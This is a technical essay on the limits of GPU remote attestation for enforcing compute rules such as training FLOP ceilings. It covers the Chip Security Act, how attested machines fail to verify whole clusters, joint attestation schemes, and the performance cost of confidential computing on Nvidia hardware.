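# From machine attestation to cluster-wide enforcement of compute rules

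## What attestation shows and what compute rules ask for

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running. Companies that rent cloud machines use it to check that a machine is genuine and has not been tampered with before they send it anything secret. Some researchers in AI governance hope to use it to check that the owners of large AI data centres respect limits on computing power, or "compute". But a machine can attest only to itself, while many of the limits under discussion concern what thousands of machines do together.

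The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip specialised for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. A server is a computer that contains several accelerators, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards; a common configuration has two CPUs and eight GPUs. Servers stand in racks, which are cabinets with shared power, cooling and network switches. A cluster is many accelerators, in one rack or hundreds, connected by links fast enough for them all to work on one job.

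A cluster carries internal traffic between its machines and external traffic to and from the outside world. When a company trains a large model, each accelerator works on its share of the calculation and has to exchange partial results with the others before any of them can continue, so the volume of internal traffic is huge. External traffic is usually far smaller. It includes training data, operators' commands and users' questions coming in, and replies and the finished model going out. An authority could limit how many chips can share a job by limiting internal traffic, and it could use a record of external traffic as evidence of what entered and left the cluster.

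### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia's H100 belongs to the first commercial generation of GPUs with confidential computing, which is hardware protection that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator while it is in use. Nvidia has published little about how the parts of this system fit together. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting the messages that pass between Nvidia's software and the chip. The account below follows theirs but adds a random number, which is standard in attestation. From here on, the Prover is the party that runs the machines and has to show compliance, and the Verifier is the party that checks.

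Attestation begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a secret key, different for every chip, into fuses on the silicon. Nobody can alter the key afterwards, and only one security engine on the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The secret key and a small piece of start-up code that nobody can rewrite form the root of trust, which every later step relies on.

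When the chip powers up, the permanent code runs first. It checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, a process called secure boot. Measured boot also records a hash of each component that started, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The H100 combines some of these measurements with its fused secret to derive the key that signs its reports, so a chip that starts from different firmware gets a different signing key.

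When the Verifier requests a report, it sends a random number it has never used before, and the chip must include that number in what it signs. Otherwise, a Prover could save one accurate report, change the firmware and keep replaying the saved copy.

The Verifier checks the certificates before it accepts any signature. The H100 has five, leading from the signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The driver on the machine supplies some of them, including the root. A tampered driver could supply a forgery, so the Verifier discards that root and uses its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

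The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The Verifier uses those version numbers to fetch the reference values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files, and compares the measurements with them. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the GPU passes and the user can start using it.

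In the set-up that Gu and colleagues examined, the software that checks the GPU runs on the same server, inside a confidential virtual machine, an encrypted compartment on the CPU that the operator cannot look into. A remote regulator would therefore have to attest that compartment too, using the CPU maker's attestation procedure, before trusting its report on the GPU. The key, certificates, revocation answers and reference values used to attest the GPU all come from one company.

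### What a pass does and does not establish

Passing an attestation check shows that a genuine chip with a particular key had approved firmware and settings when it signed. That is most of what matters to a bank that wants to process customer records on a rented GPU.

The attestation report shows almost nothing about what the chip is doing. Its records are hashes of firmware and configuration, which would be the same whether the chip was training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. The report doesn't include the chip's location, a count of its operations or a list of the other chips it is exchanging data with. It can also be out of date within a minute, because the operator can restart the machine with something else on it, and the Verifier will not detect the change until it requests another report.

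The measurements can extend further up, to the job itself, but only to some degree. The CPU's attestation can cover the software that the operator loads into the confidential virtual machine at launch, so a Prover could promise to run one approved program and the Verifier could check its hash. But training software is general-purpose. The same code can train a small model or an enormous one, depending on a settings file and data that arrive after launch, and the program's hash gives no information about either. The promise is useful only if the approved program itself restricts which settings and data it accepts, and if the Verifier has read the program closely enough to be confident that it does.

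Even within its proper scope, the verdict rests on assumptions that suit cloud customers better than regulators. Nvidia's security model leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues call such attacks technically challenging and likely to ruin the chip. Those obstacles are more reassuring when the worry is a dishonest technician at a cloud company than when the Prover owns the building, has thousands of chips to practise on and can accept breaking a few. The model also leaves out availability. Whoever controls the host can always cut the machine off, and the Verifier must then decide how to interpret the missing report.

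"Approved" also means approved by Nvidia, which is a weaker assurance than the Verifier's own understanding. Gu and colleagues ran a program that read through the H100's control registers, small memory locations that govern its settings, in about 4.2 million steps. With the protected mode on, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. No public document explains what most registers do, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain the exposed ones. They could test only one of the server's eight GPUs this way because their host did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs.

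### Three kinds of rule

The most discussed rule that an authority might apply to a cluster is a ceiling on training operations, under which nobody may use more than a set number of FLOPs to train one model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation (roughly, one addition or multiplication). Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOPs. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so a single chip would need 10^11 seconds, or some 3,000 years, to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days at full speed, and longer in practice, because no real job keeps every chip fully busy. No individual machine comes near the ceiling. The rule limits the total operations that a training job performs across many machines over months, and the job may move from one set of chips to another during that time.

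Under a declared-workloads-only rule, the Prover tells the Verifier which workloads (jobs) the cluster runs, and all others are forbidden. Such a rule could support a treaty that lets states keep answering users' requests with existing models but bans training new ones. To show compliance, the Prover needs evidence that nothing else ran, which is much harder to produce than evidence that the declared jobs did.

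Attestation comes closest to meeting the needs of rules on permitted locations or owners, because these rules apply to individual chips. The fused key identifies the chip, and a register could link that key to a buyer and an address. But a chip boots the same firmware after it is resold or shipped across a border, so evidence of its location has to come from another source.

For any of these rules, verification means learning whether the Prover kept it, while enforcement means preventing or penalizing a breach. A speed camera is a tool of verification, and the fine that follows is enforcement, as would be a device in the engine that held the car to the limit. Attestation by itself is a tool of verification. It becomes enforcement only when someone attaches a consequence to a failed or missing report, such as denying the chip its next licence to run.

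### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest United States law has come to requiring this sort of evidence from AI chips, and at the start of December 2026 it was still a bill. Maggie Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December, citing people familiar with private negotiations, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

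The bill is a response to the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China despite US restrictions on their sale there. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reported that US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with illegally routing $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Eight members of the House introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) said it would require chipmakers to build location-verification technology into chips before exporting them.

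According to Eastland, the version cleared in December would direct the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed the ways to comply: facility inspections, company statements, or a "ping", in which the chip signals its location when it comes online.

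One way to check a chip's location is to time its signed reply to a ping. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a correctly signed answer within four milliseconds cannot be more than about 400 kilometres from the server. Relaying the message only adds delay, so the chip's holder can make it seem farther away than it is but not nearer, unless the holder extracts the key from the silicon. Attestation's fused key would therefore be useful for signing these replies under a location rule.

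All of these measures are for verification. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) pointed out that the Act, if passed, will let the authorities locate chips but not disable those found in the wrong place. The omission looks deliberate. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted that the draft bill avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study. Nvidia had campaigned hard against such controls. In August, Taipei Times (2025) quoted its position that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

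Whether even the tracking would work has been disputed throughout. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, described a different response in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm this.

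Foster's word alone would not settle much, because he wants the bill to pass and other testimony conflicts with his. *He Wants This To Go Fast* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that former congressional staffers told Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia had described the requirement as impossible without entirely new technology, and the resulting tracking as easy to spoof. But some evidence does not depend on anyone's recollection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia sells software called Fleet Intelligence that can verify the location and authenticity of GPUs in a data centre, and on 30 November it announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* (Korea JoongAng Daily) reported that the software was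 by then running on more than 100,000 GPUs.

The claim that this is infeasible therefore looks hard to defend where the customer cooperates. A better objection is that it is untested on customers who don't, who are the bill's target. The Korean paper, citing TechCrunch, noted that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled stock. A timed ping has a similar weakness. It can prove that a chip is where it should be, but it will get no reply from a chip that somebody has unplugged and driven to a port. A missing reply could still be a useful reason to send an inspector. In a letter that Senator Cotton's office published, the senators behind the bill conceded that "no tool is foolproof".

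None of this covers what a cluster computes. A hundred thousand lawfully exported chips in an approved building would satisfy the Act whatever model they were training. As Eastland describes it, the requirement covers chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to clusters inside the United States. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require someone to verify an advanced GPU's licence before the GPU can connect. That would add enforcement, but the licence would still not restrict which jobs the chip runs.

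A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 comes somewhat nearer to regulating use. It caps how much time Chinese companies may rent on chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimated that such rentals supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a data-centre operator can now need a licence just to start using chips already on site to supply "significant computing power" to a company headquartered in China. Whether an operator needs a licence depends on who the customer is and how much computing many machines have together delivered to it, and the attestation of any one machine shows neither.

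## Why attested machines do not add up to a verified cluster

Suppose, for illustration, that a company trains a model on 16,384 accelerators, all of which pass attestation, and that the law sets a limit of 10^26 FLOPs per model. If each accelerator performs an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOPs a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, together they perform about 6.6 × 10^18 a second and reach the limit in about 177 days. By then, each accelerator has performed about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 1/16,384 of the limit.

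The Verifier now holds 16,384 valid reports and still can't tell whether the company kept the rule. It needs five further facts, and no machine's report contains any of them:

- completeness: whether every machine that worked on the job has reported
- connection: which machines exchanged data with each other
- continuity: whether each machine stayed in its attested state for the whole job
- meaning: what all the operations were for
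- aggregation: whether several declared jobs were really parts of one

A better chip would not solve this by itself. Even if every report included an accurate count of operations, the Verifier could only add up the counts it received.

### Completeness and connection

If only 12,000 of the 16,384 accelerators reported, their counts would total about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOPs, well under the ceiling, and every count would be correct. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that measurements of a training run are complete only if the Verifier knows how the operator configured the cluster and which devices belonged to it. Otherwise the developer can report selectively.

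*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests four ways to show that no report is missing. Each report would be a "workload certificate", a chip's signed statement of the code and data behind a result, which is fuller than today's reports. Each chip could store a running count of the certificates it has signed, so that a Verifier who holds 40 certificates from a chip whose count is 41 knows that one is missing. A chip that never loses power could keep its certificates in memory, along with proof that it has not restarted. The Verifier could check that the declared jobs explain nearly all the chip time the cluster could have delivered, a method called compute accounting. Or a chip could lose some of its functions unless the Verifier confirmed, on schedule, that its certificates had arrived.

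The count, the memory and the accounting all start from a list of chips the Verifier already knows about, and they show whether anything from those chips has been withheld. Only the last idea, a form of licensing, would affect an unregistered chip, and only if the manufacturer had built the licensing into it.

The Verifier also has to know which of the reporting machines worked together, since 16,384 accelerators in one building might be running one job or two hundred. The hardware does not collect this information in one place. As O'Gara and colleagues explain, a server's CPU can detect the server's internal links and network ports, while network cards and switches receive information only about the devices plugged directly into them. Cluster-management software, including several Nvidia programs, gives the operator a detailed map. But the operator is the Prover, and it is unclear whether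 an authority could rely on that software without making tampering easy. Data centres also arrange their networks differently and buy equipment from different suppliers, each with its own tools.

The links between machines could provide better evidence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor", an auditable component beside an accelerator that monitors its use and applies agreed rules. If these processors encrypted the traffic between accelerators and controlled the key exchange, a record of the keys would show which machines were able to communicate. A verifier would also need a record of the traffic to find out whether they did and how much data they sent.

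### Continuity

An attestation report covers only the moment it is signed, but the job in the example lasts 177 days. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware stayed in place between reports. A firmware update could remove the option to turn off secure boot. A hardware counter could advance on every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware, which would permanently record any lapse. Electricity meters outside the chip could provide evidence that it ran without interruption.

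The Verifier could also query the machines at random times and demand a fast answer. If it queried each machine once an hour on average, a one-hour lapse would have a 63 per cent chance of coinciding with a query, and a ten-hour lapse would have a better than 99.99 per cent chance. A violation large enough to matter would need many machines to lapse for a long time, so it would be likely to coincide with a query. However, live queries may be incompatible with an air gap, the complete separation from outside networks that a Prover may want for its own security.

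The cluster's membership also changes. According to O'Gara and colleagues, accelerators and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that any scheme has to allow for swapping units. A list of members drawn up on the first day would soon be wrong, so the Verifier needs a dated log of membership changes. Each replacement has to pass the same checks as the original.

### Meaning

Most operations in a large training job are matrix multiplications, in which a chip multiplies one grid of numbers by another. Answering users' questions also uses matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator, seen in isolation, may appear to be doing only this standard arithmetic. They therefore consider the flow of data between accelerators very important for any guarantee about a job that runs across many of them.

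Training does leave signs in that flow, because the accelerators repeatedly combine their partial results in operations called "all-reduces". Baker and colleagues note that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are involved in these operations and form the cluster's main output at the end. O'Gara and colleagues add the number of accelerators and a steady throughput near the peak as signs of frontier-scale training. These patterns would help sort a cooperative company's jobs, but as O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge, they are weaker evidence about a Prover with a motive to change them.

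The scheme that Baker and colleagues outline would therefore use declarations as well as patterns. When the Prover loaded a job, it would declare whether the job was training or inference (running a finished model) and which parts of memory would hold the weights and the data. Software that the Verifier trusts would check the declaration against what the machines did, or sign a log for the Verifier to check later. The paper lists this check as an open research problem because it has to work even if the Prover has disguised the model or the data.

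Rules about training data raise a further difficulty because developers often split a large model into stages that run on different accelerators, and only some of those chips handle the input data. The others receive intermediate results, so even an accurate report from one of them would give the Verifier no direct information about that data.

### Aggregation

The company in the example could declare four training jobs of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs each. It might run them side by side, each on 4,096 accelerators for 177 days, or one after another, each on the whole cluster for 44 days. Either way, each job is at a quarter of the ceiling, so its declaration looks compliant.

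If the four jobs produce four separate models, the company has kept the rule. But if each job starts from the model the previous one produced, the company has trained one model with 10^26 FLOPs and reached the ceiling. The same is true if the four jobs run side by side and pool their results as they go. The cluster performs 10^26 operations in all three cases, so even an exact count of operations cannot distinguish the lawful case from the other two.

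The Verifier still needs evidence of which weights each job started and finished with, and of whether jobs running at the same time exchanged data. Hashes of the weights could supply part of this. If one job's starting hash equals another's finishing hash, the first job started from the second job's output. The absence of a match proves less, because the Verifier would still have to establish that the job used the declared weights. The rule also has to define a single run, because developers routinely train a model further for particular purposes, and the definition determines whether that later training counts towards the total.

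The chips used in a training run need not be in the same building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that improved methods of distributed training could let several pools of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They expect large runs to happen in a few big data centres if there is no ban. Attempts to evade a ban would probably be covert and could be highly distributed, so inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small sites. O'Gara and colleagues add that the sites might be in different countries, and that monitoring more of them involves many more organisations and raises greater privacy concerns. A rule that appears to cover only a few very large clusters could therefore require information about many smaller ones.

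### What the Verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four parts, two about what the Prover has declared and two about what it has not. In 1A, the Verifier establishes that the Prover really did the training or deployment it described. In 1B, the Verifier establishes that those uses have the required properties, such as total compute below the ceiling or a passing score on a safety test. In 2A, it establishes that known clusters had no undeclared use, and in 2B, that there are no hidden clusters.

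If all four claims are true, nobody has used AI compute in a forbidden way on a large scale. "Large scale" here means thousands of high-end chips for several months. The framework may miss uses much smaller than that.

Machine attestation helps with these parts very unevenly.

| What the Verifier must establish | What machine attestation offers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: declared uses are as claimed | Evidence of genuine chips and approved firmware, which certificates could extend to the code and data behind a result | A list of the machines in the job, and a check that the declared model and data are the real ones |
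| 1B: declared uses have the required properties | A protected place to run an agreed test without exposing the model | A test that measures what the rule is about, applied to related jobs together |
| 2A: no undeclared use of known clusters | Little, unless firmware that the Prover cannot remove logs every job | Proof that no log is missing, or an account of all the chip time |
| 2B: no hidden clusters | Nothing, because the Verifier receives no reports from a chip it doesn't know about | Tracing of chips from the factory, inspections, whistleblowers or intelligence |

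The help with 1B is the closest to practical use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has already piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using existing confidential-computing hardware. Baker and colleagues think workload certificates could eventually complete 1A, 1B and 2A, but only with chips much more secure than those they found on the market in 2025. They judged the security features of the current and next generations unlikely to be robust, and noted that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

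The split job shows why the Verifier has to use 1A and 1B together. If the company describes its second job as training a new model when the job continued the first, the declaration is false and the failure belongs under 1A. If the company describes all four jobs truthfully, each passes the test under 1B when checked separately, and the violation appears only when the Verifier applies that test to their combined total.

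A set of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a Prover who wanted to cheat would do so where detection was least likely. Baker and colleagues recognise that this rule of thumb ignores small violations that add up. Suppose the Verifier could reliably detect 10^26 undeclared FLOPs on known clusters, and the same amount on hidden ones, but nothing less. A Prover could then perform 6 × 10^25 in each place, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed a 10^26 ceiling without triggering either check. They propose a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each check to 5 × 10^25, so that whatever escaped both checks would add up to less than 10^26. Each check would then have to be twice as sensitive.

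### Mixed clusters

The example so far assumes that every accelerator can produce the required evidence, but real clusters may also include chips that do not follow the reporting protocol. Compliant chips could then exchange data with machines that keep no log, or take instructions from them, and the record of the job would have gaps even though every certificate in it was genuine.

A cluster can contain machines both with and without new security hardware even if nobody is cheating. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add this hardware to all the leading accelerator designs. Once a new generation is on sale, the old one remains useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers began work.

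Baker and colleagues propose two answers. In the first, a compliant chip checks every other chip in its cluster by asking it for a separate certificate, signed by the Verifier, showing that it also runs the protocol. In the second, the CPU in charge of the job keeps track of every chip in the cluster and includes their identities in the job's certificate, so the Verifier could spot an unauthorised addition or an omission. Both approaches also need a way to ensure that a connection persists after the check, for which the paper suggests encryption, occasional new challenges, electronic measurements or tamper-evident cameras.

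Mutual checking seems the stricter of the two, since compliant chips could refuse to work with any machine that failed. But an older chip that cannot run the protocol would also fail, so during the transition the authority would have to exclude such chips or make exceptions for them. A list of members could accommodate older chips, because the Verifier would see them and could decide how to treat them. However, the whole certificate would then depend on one CPU having a full view of the cluster, which an ordinary CPU lacks.

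The list must cover more than accelerators. For example, some network switches perform calculations on the data passing through them, and Petrie and Aarne note that in an encrypted cluster those switches would have to be trusted members too.

Reuel and colleagues (2024) had already identified this gap in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They wanted a way to verify which chips belong to the same cluster. They also listed as an open question how remote attestation could work for mixed hardware and for "disaggregated" machines, whose components sit in separate units on a network instead of in one box. They named Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open-source projects for building roots of trust, as possible starting points.

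Progress since then has consisted mostly of proposals. Petrie and Aarne have contributed a protocol for exchanging keys. Baker and colleagues have contributed the two answers above, but they say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues were still asking how to identify different kinds of device securely, and how to combine checks on individual devices into one system that verifies how many are connected.

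*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) presents software that a customer can run inside a rented job without a key from the manufacturer. The software identifies the class of GPU partly by timing memory accesses. On Nvidia's B200, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, it detected a 15.5-nanosecond delay for crossing between them. The certificate it produces covers the GPU's identity, class and approximate location. This could be valuable for hardware that offers customers no attestation of its own, but the certificate describes only a single GPU.

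*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) treats the cluster as a single object and does not rely on reports from individual machines. It proposes putting network taps, devices that copy or hash the data passing over a link, on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. The design addresses 1A and 2A for the cluster as a whole and leaves 1B and 2B to other methods. It depends on physical monitoring to ensure that all traffic passes through the taps. An undeclared job could still run inside the cluster, but the design is meant to make it infeasible for the Prover to get the results out unnoticed.

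## Attesting many machines as one unit

Network taps treat a cluster as one unit by recording the traffic at its edges. Joint attestation aims for a similar result by combining the machines' own reports into one that covers a whole server, rack or hall. If joint attestation worked for an entire cluster, the Verifier would know which machines belonged to the cluster and which of them could exchange data.

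### Bundled reports

In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published RFC 9334, which sets out a general architecture for remote attestation called RATS. It describes two ways to attest a system with several parts. In layered attestation, the parts start one after another and each measures the next before it runs, as the H100's firmware does. In composite attestation, the parts run side by side. RFC 9334's example is a large network router built from many cards. Each card signs evidence about itself, but only the main card can communicate with the outside world. The main card, or "lead attester", gathers the others' evidence, adds its own and sends the bundle to the Verifier.

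The lead attester may instead check the other cards itself and send only its conclusions. This makes the report shorter, but a compromised lead attester could then pass off a bad card as a good one.

An AI server can work the same way, with the CPU's confidential virtual machine as lead attester for eight GPUs. If the virtual machine forwards the GPUs' signed reports unchanged, the Verifier can check each one. As in a single attestation, every GPU has to sign the Verifier's latest random number.

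Eight valid reports in one bundle do not prove that the eight GPUs are connected, or even in the same building. The Prover could relay the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return its answer while an unattested GPU did the work. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, described this as an open problem in the abstract of a June conference talk. They wanted ways to bind separate components into one trusted subsystem so that nobody could relay answers or substitute parts. As a partial remedy, each GPU could include a public key in its signed report and use the matching secret key to set up its encrypted links. A cheating Prover would then have to relay both the challenge and all the job's traffic through the genuine GPU.

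### Checking neighbours in a tree

Research on networks of small devices, such as industrial sensors, offers a way to attest far more machines. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) describes an attestation scheme for large groups of such devices. The operator gives each device a certificate containing the hash of its approved software, and neighbouring devices exchange certificates and agree on shared keys. To start a check, the Verifier sends a random number to any one device, which becomes the root of a tree. The root passes the request to its neighbours, which pass it to theirs, until it reaches every device.

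Each device then measures its own software and sends the result to the device above it, which compares the result with the certificate. That device also counts how many devices below it took part and how many passed, and sends both totals upwards. The root signs the final totals and sends them to the Verifier, which compares them with the number of devices it expects. If one accelerator out of 16,384 failed, the totals would show that one had failed but not which one. An extension of SEDA can add the identities of devices that fail.

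Checking n devices through a tree takes about 2n messages, the same as checking them separately, because each device receives a request and returns a reply. But the Verifier handles only two of those messages, and the waiting time grows with the depth of the tree instead of the number of devices. If each device has eight others directly below it, all 16,384 accelerators fit within five steps of the root. If every accelerator checked every other one, as in one of the proposals by Baker and colleagues, there would be n(n−1)/2 pairs to check, or about 134 million.

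An offline device lowers the totals and cuts off every device below it until the tree re-forms. This would happen often in a large training cluster. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. If the authority treated every shortfall as a violation, it would raise false alarms daily, but if it ignored small ones, the Prover could quietly take machines out. The Verifier needs to know which machines are missing and why, and SEDA's totals do not include that information.

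As with single reports, a device can also change its software unnoticed between rounds. Physical tampering is a related problem. *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016), a protocol unrelated to the US defence agency, has devices exchange regular "heartbeat" signals and record any that go missing, on the assumption that anyone who opens a device has to take it offline for a while.

SEDA assumes that attackers can alter a device's software but cannot break into its hardware. This assumption suits compute rules poorly because the Prover owns the hardware. If the Prover extracted a key from one device, it could fake good results for every device below that one. *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) reduces this risk by merging the devices' signatures into one that anyone can check, so the Verifier need not trust the devices in between.

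In a data centre, it may be simpler to skip the summary and send the Verifier every report. Even if each full report took up 10 kilobytes, 16,384 of them would total about 164 megabytes, which an AI cluster's network can easily carry. Battery-powered sensors may still need to send summaries. It is harder to show that the machines behind those reports are the ones doing the job together.

### Which links the hardware protects

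That task depends on the links between the chips. A CPU and a GPU usually communicate over PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer. Nvidia's GPUs communicate with each other over the much faster NVLink, often through switch chips called NVSwitches. The protection on these links differs across Nvidia's last three generations, which are Hopper (including the H100), Blackwell and Rubin, in that order.

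| Hardware | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | Largest protected unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard mode | Encrypted | None | 1 GPU |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted | Treated as private because one customer has the whole server | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell server with Intel CPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin rack, as Nvidia describes it | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 GPUs |

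Nvidia says the second Hopper mode is generally available for eight-GPU servers. It gives less assurance under a compute rule, because a Prover who owns the building could attach a probe to the links.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) stated in April that current GPU confidential computing did not yet support workloads on several GPUs. The statement, which relies on an earlier proposal and appears in a discussion of the H100, is accurate for Hopper's standard mode. However, Protected PCIe is already an exception, and Blackwell servers can encrypt the traffic between GPUs. Ansari's wider point still holds because frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators, while Blackwell's protected unit contains at most eight.

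The evidence for Blackwell comes from two papers whose authors work for companies in the confidential-computing business. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs and Intel processors. They assigned two of the GPUs to one confidential virtual machine and copied data between them over NVLink at 510.4 gigabytes a second. With NVLink turned off, Nvidia's communication software fell back on an ordinary network protocol, which ran at about 10 megabytes a second. Moving 100 gigabytes takes a fifth of a second over NVLink and nearly three hours over the network protocol. The network protocol is compatible with confidential computing but too slow for training a large model.

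Yin and Wang also ran two protected pairs side by side, and each virtual machine could detect only its own two GPUs. Their four-GPU group started up with healthy links, but they ran no calculations on it. A bug in the host's software prevented them from testing calculations on all eight GPUs. They had the server for a limited time and ran most tests only once.

They also found that the customer cannot attest Fabric Manager, its settings or the switches' routing tables. Fabric Manager is a program that runs on the host, outside the protected area, and sets up the switches, so it determines which GPUs can exchange data. This gap matters more for compute rules than for cloud customers, because under a compute rule the Prover runs the host and so would control which GPUs are connected. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can be attested, and signing the routing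 tables.

Protection is weakest between servers. In large clusters, network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly, using GPUDirect RDMA. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that turning on confidential computing blocks this direct access. Data then has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, to the other server's CPU and then to the other GPU, over an encrypted PCIe path that runs at about 10 gigabytes a second. The paper did not measure how this would affect a job spread over several servers. A newer standard called TDISP could bring network cards inside the protected boundary, but the hardware and drivers tested did not yet support it.

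### The cost of protected training

Asad and Grunseid measured training on all eight GPUs of one server, using Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU. They ran each test on the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13 per cent longer. A second model, which activates only part of its network for each input, took 11 per cent longer. When they trained the first model in 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown rose to 24 per cent.

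The paper attributes all of the slowdown to encrypted communication, because the GPUs' calculations ran at almost full speed. In tests on four B200s, encryption cut the speed of copying over NVLink by 11 to 18 per cent and made small writes take about four times as long. For the all-reduces used in training, throughput fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a loss of 16 per cent, though the paper gives it as 10 per cent.

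Older figures for protected training look far worse. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) imitated the encryption with their own GPU programs because Nvidia had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019.

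Their analysis helps to explain why. In the usual form of all-reduce, n GPUs pass data around a ring in 2(n−1) stages. At each stage, every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another, so a training step with k all-reduces requires 4k(n−1) security operations per GPU. GPT-2-XL used 142 all-reduces per step, which on four GPUs gives 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per GPU. When Lee and colleagues grouped the results into fewer, larger exchanges, the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

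The formula is still a good reason to avoid many small exchanges, but the slowdowns are not a reliable measure of how much protection slows training today. Lee and colleagues checked their imitation against a real H100, but they used only a single GPU, so the check could not cover encrypted links between GPUs. The B200 results are the better guide for training inside one server.

Confidential computing can slow a model much less when it answers users' questions than when it trains. Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses of about 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured systems, though standard software could lose 30 to 40 per cent. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* supports the lower range, claiming that protected systems reach 98 per cent of normal performance. An authority that required confidential computing would therefore modestly slow a company serving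 a finished model and would slow a company training within a server more. The slowdown for a company training across many servers has not been measured.

### The first protected racks

Nvidia presents Vera Rubin as the first generation to extend this protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every data path among these components.

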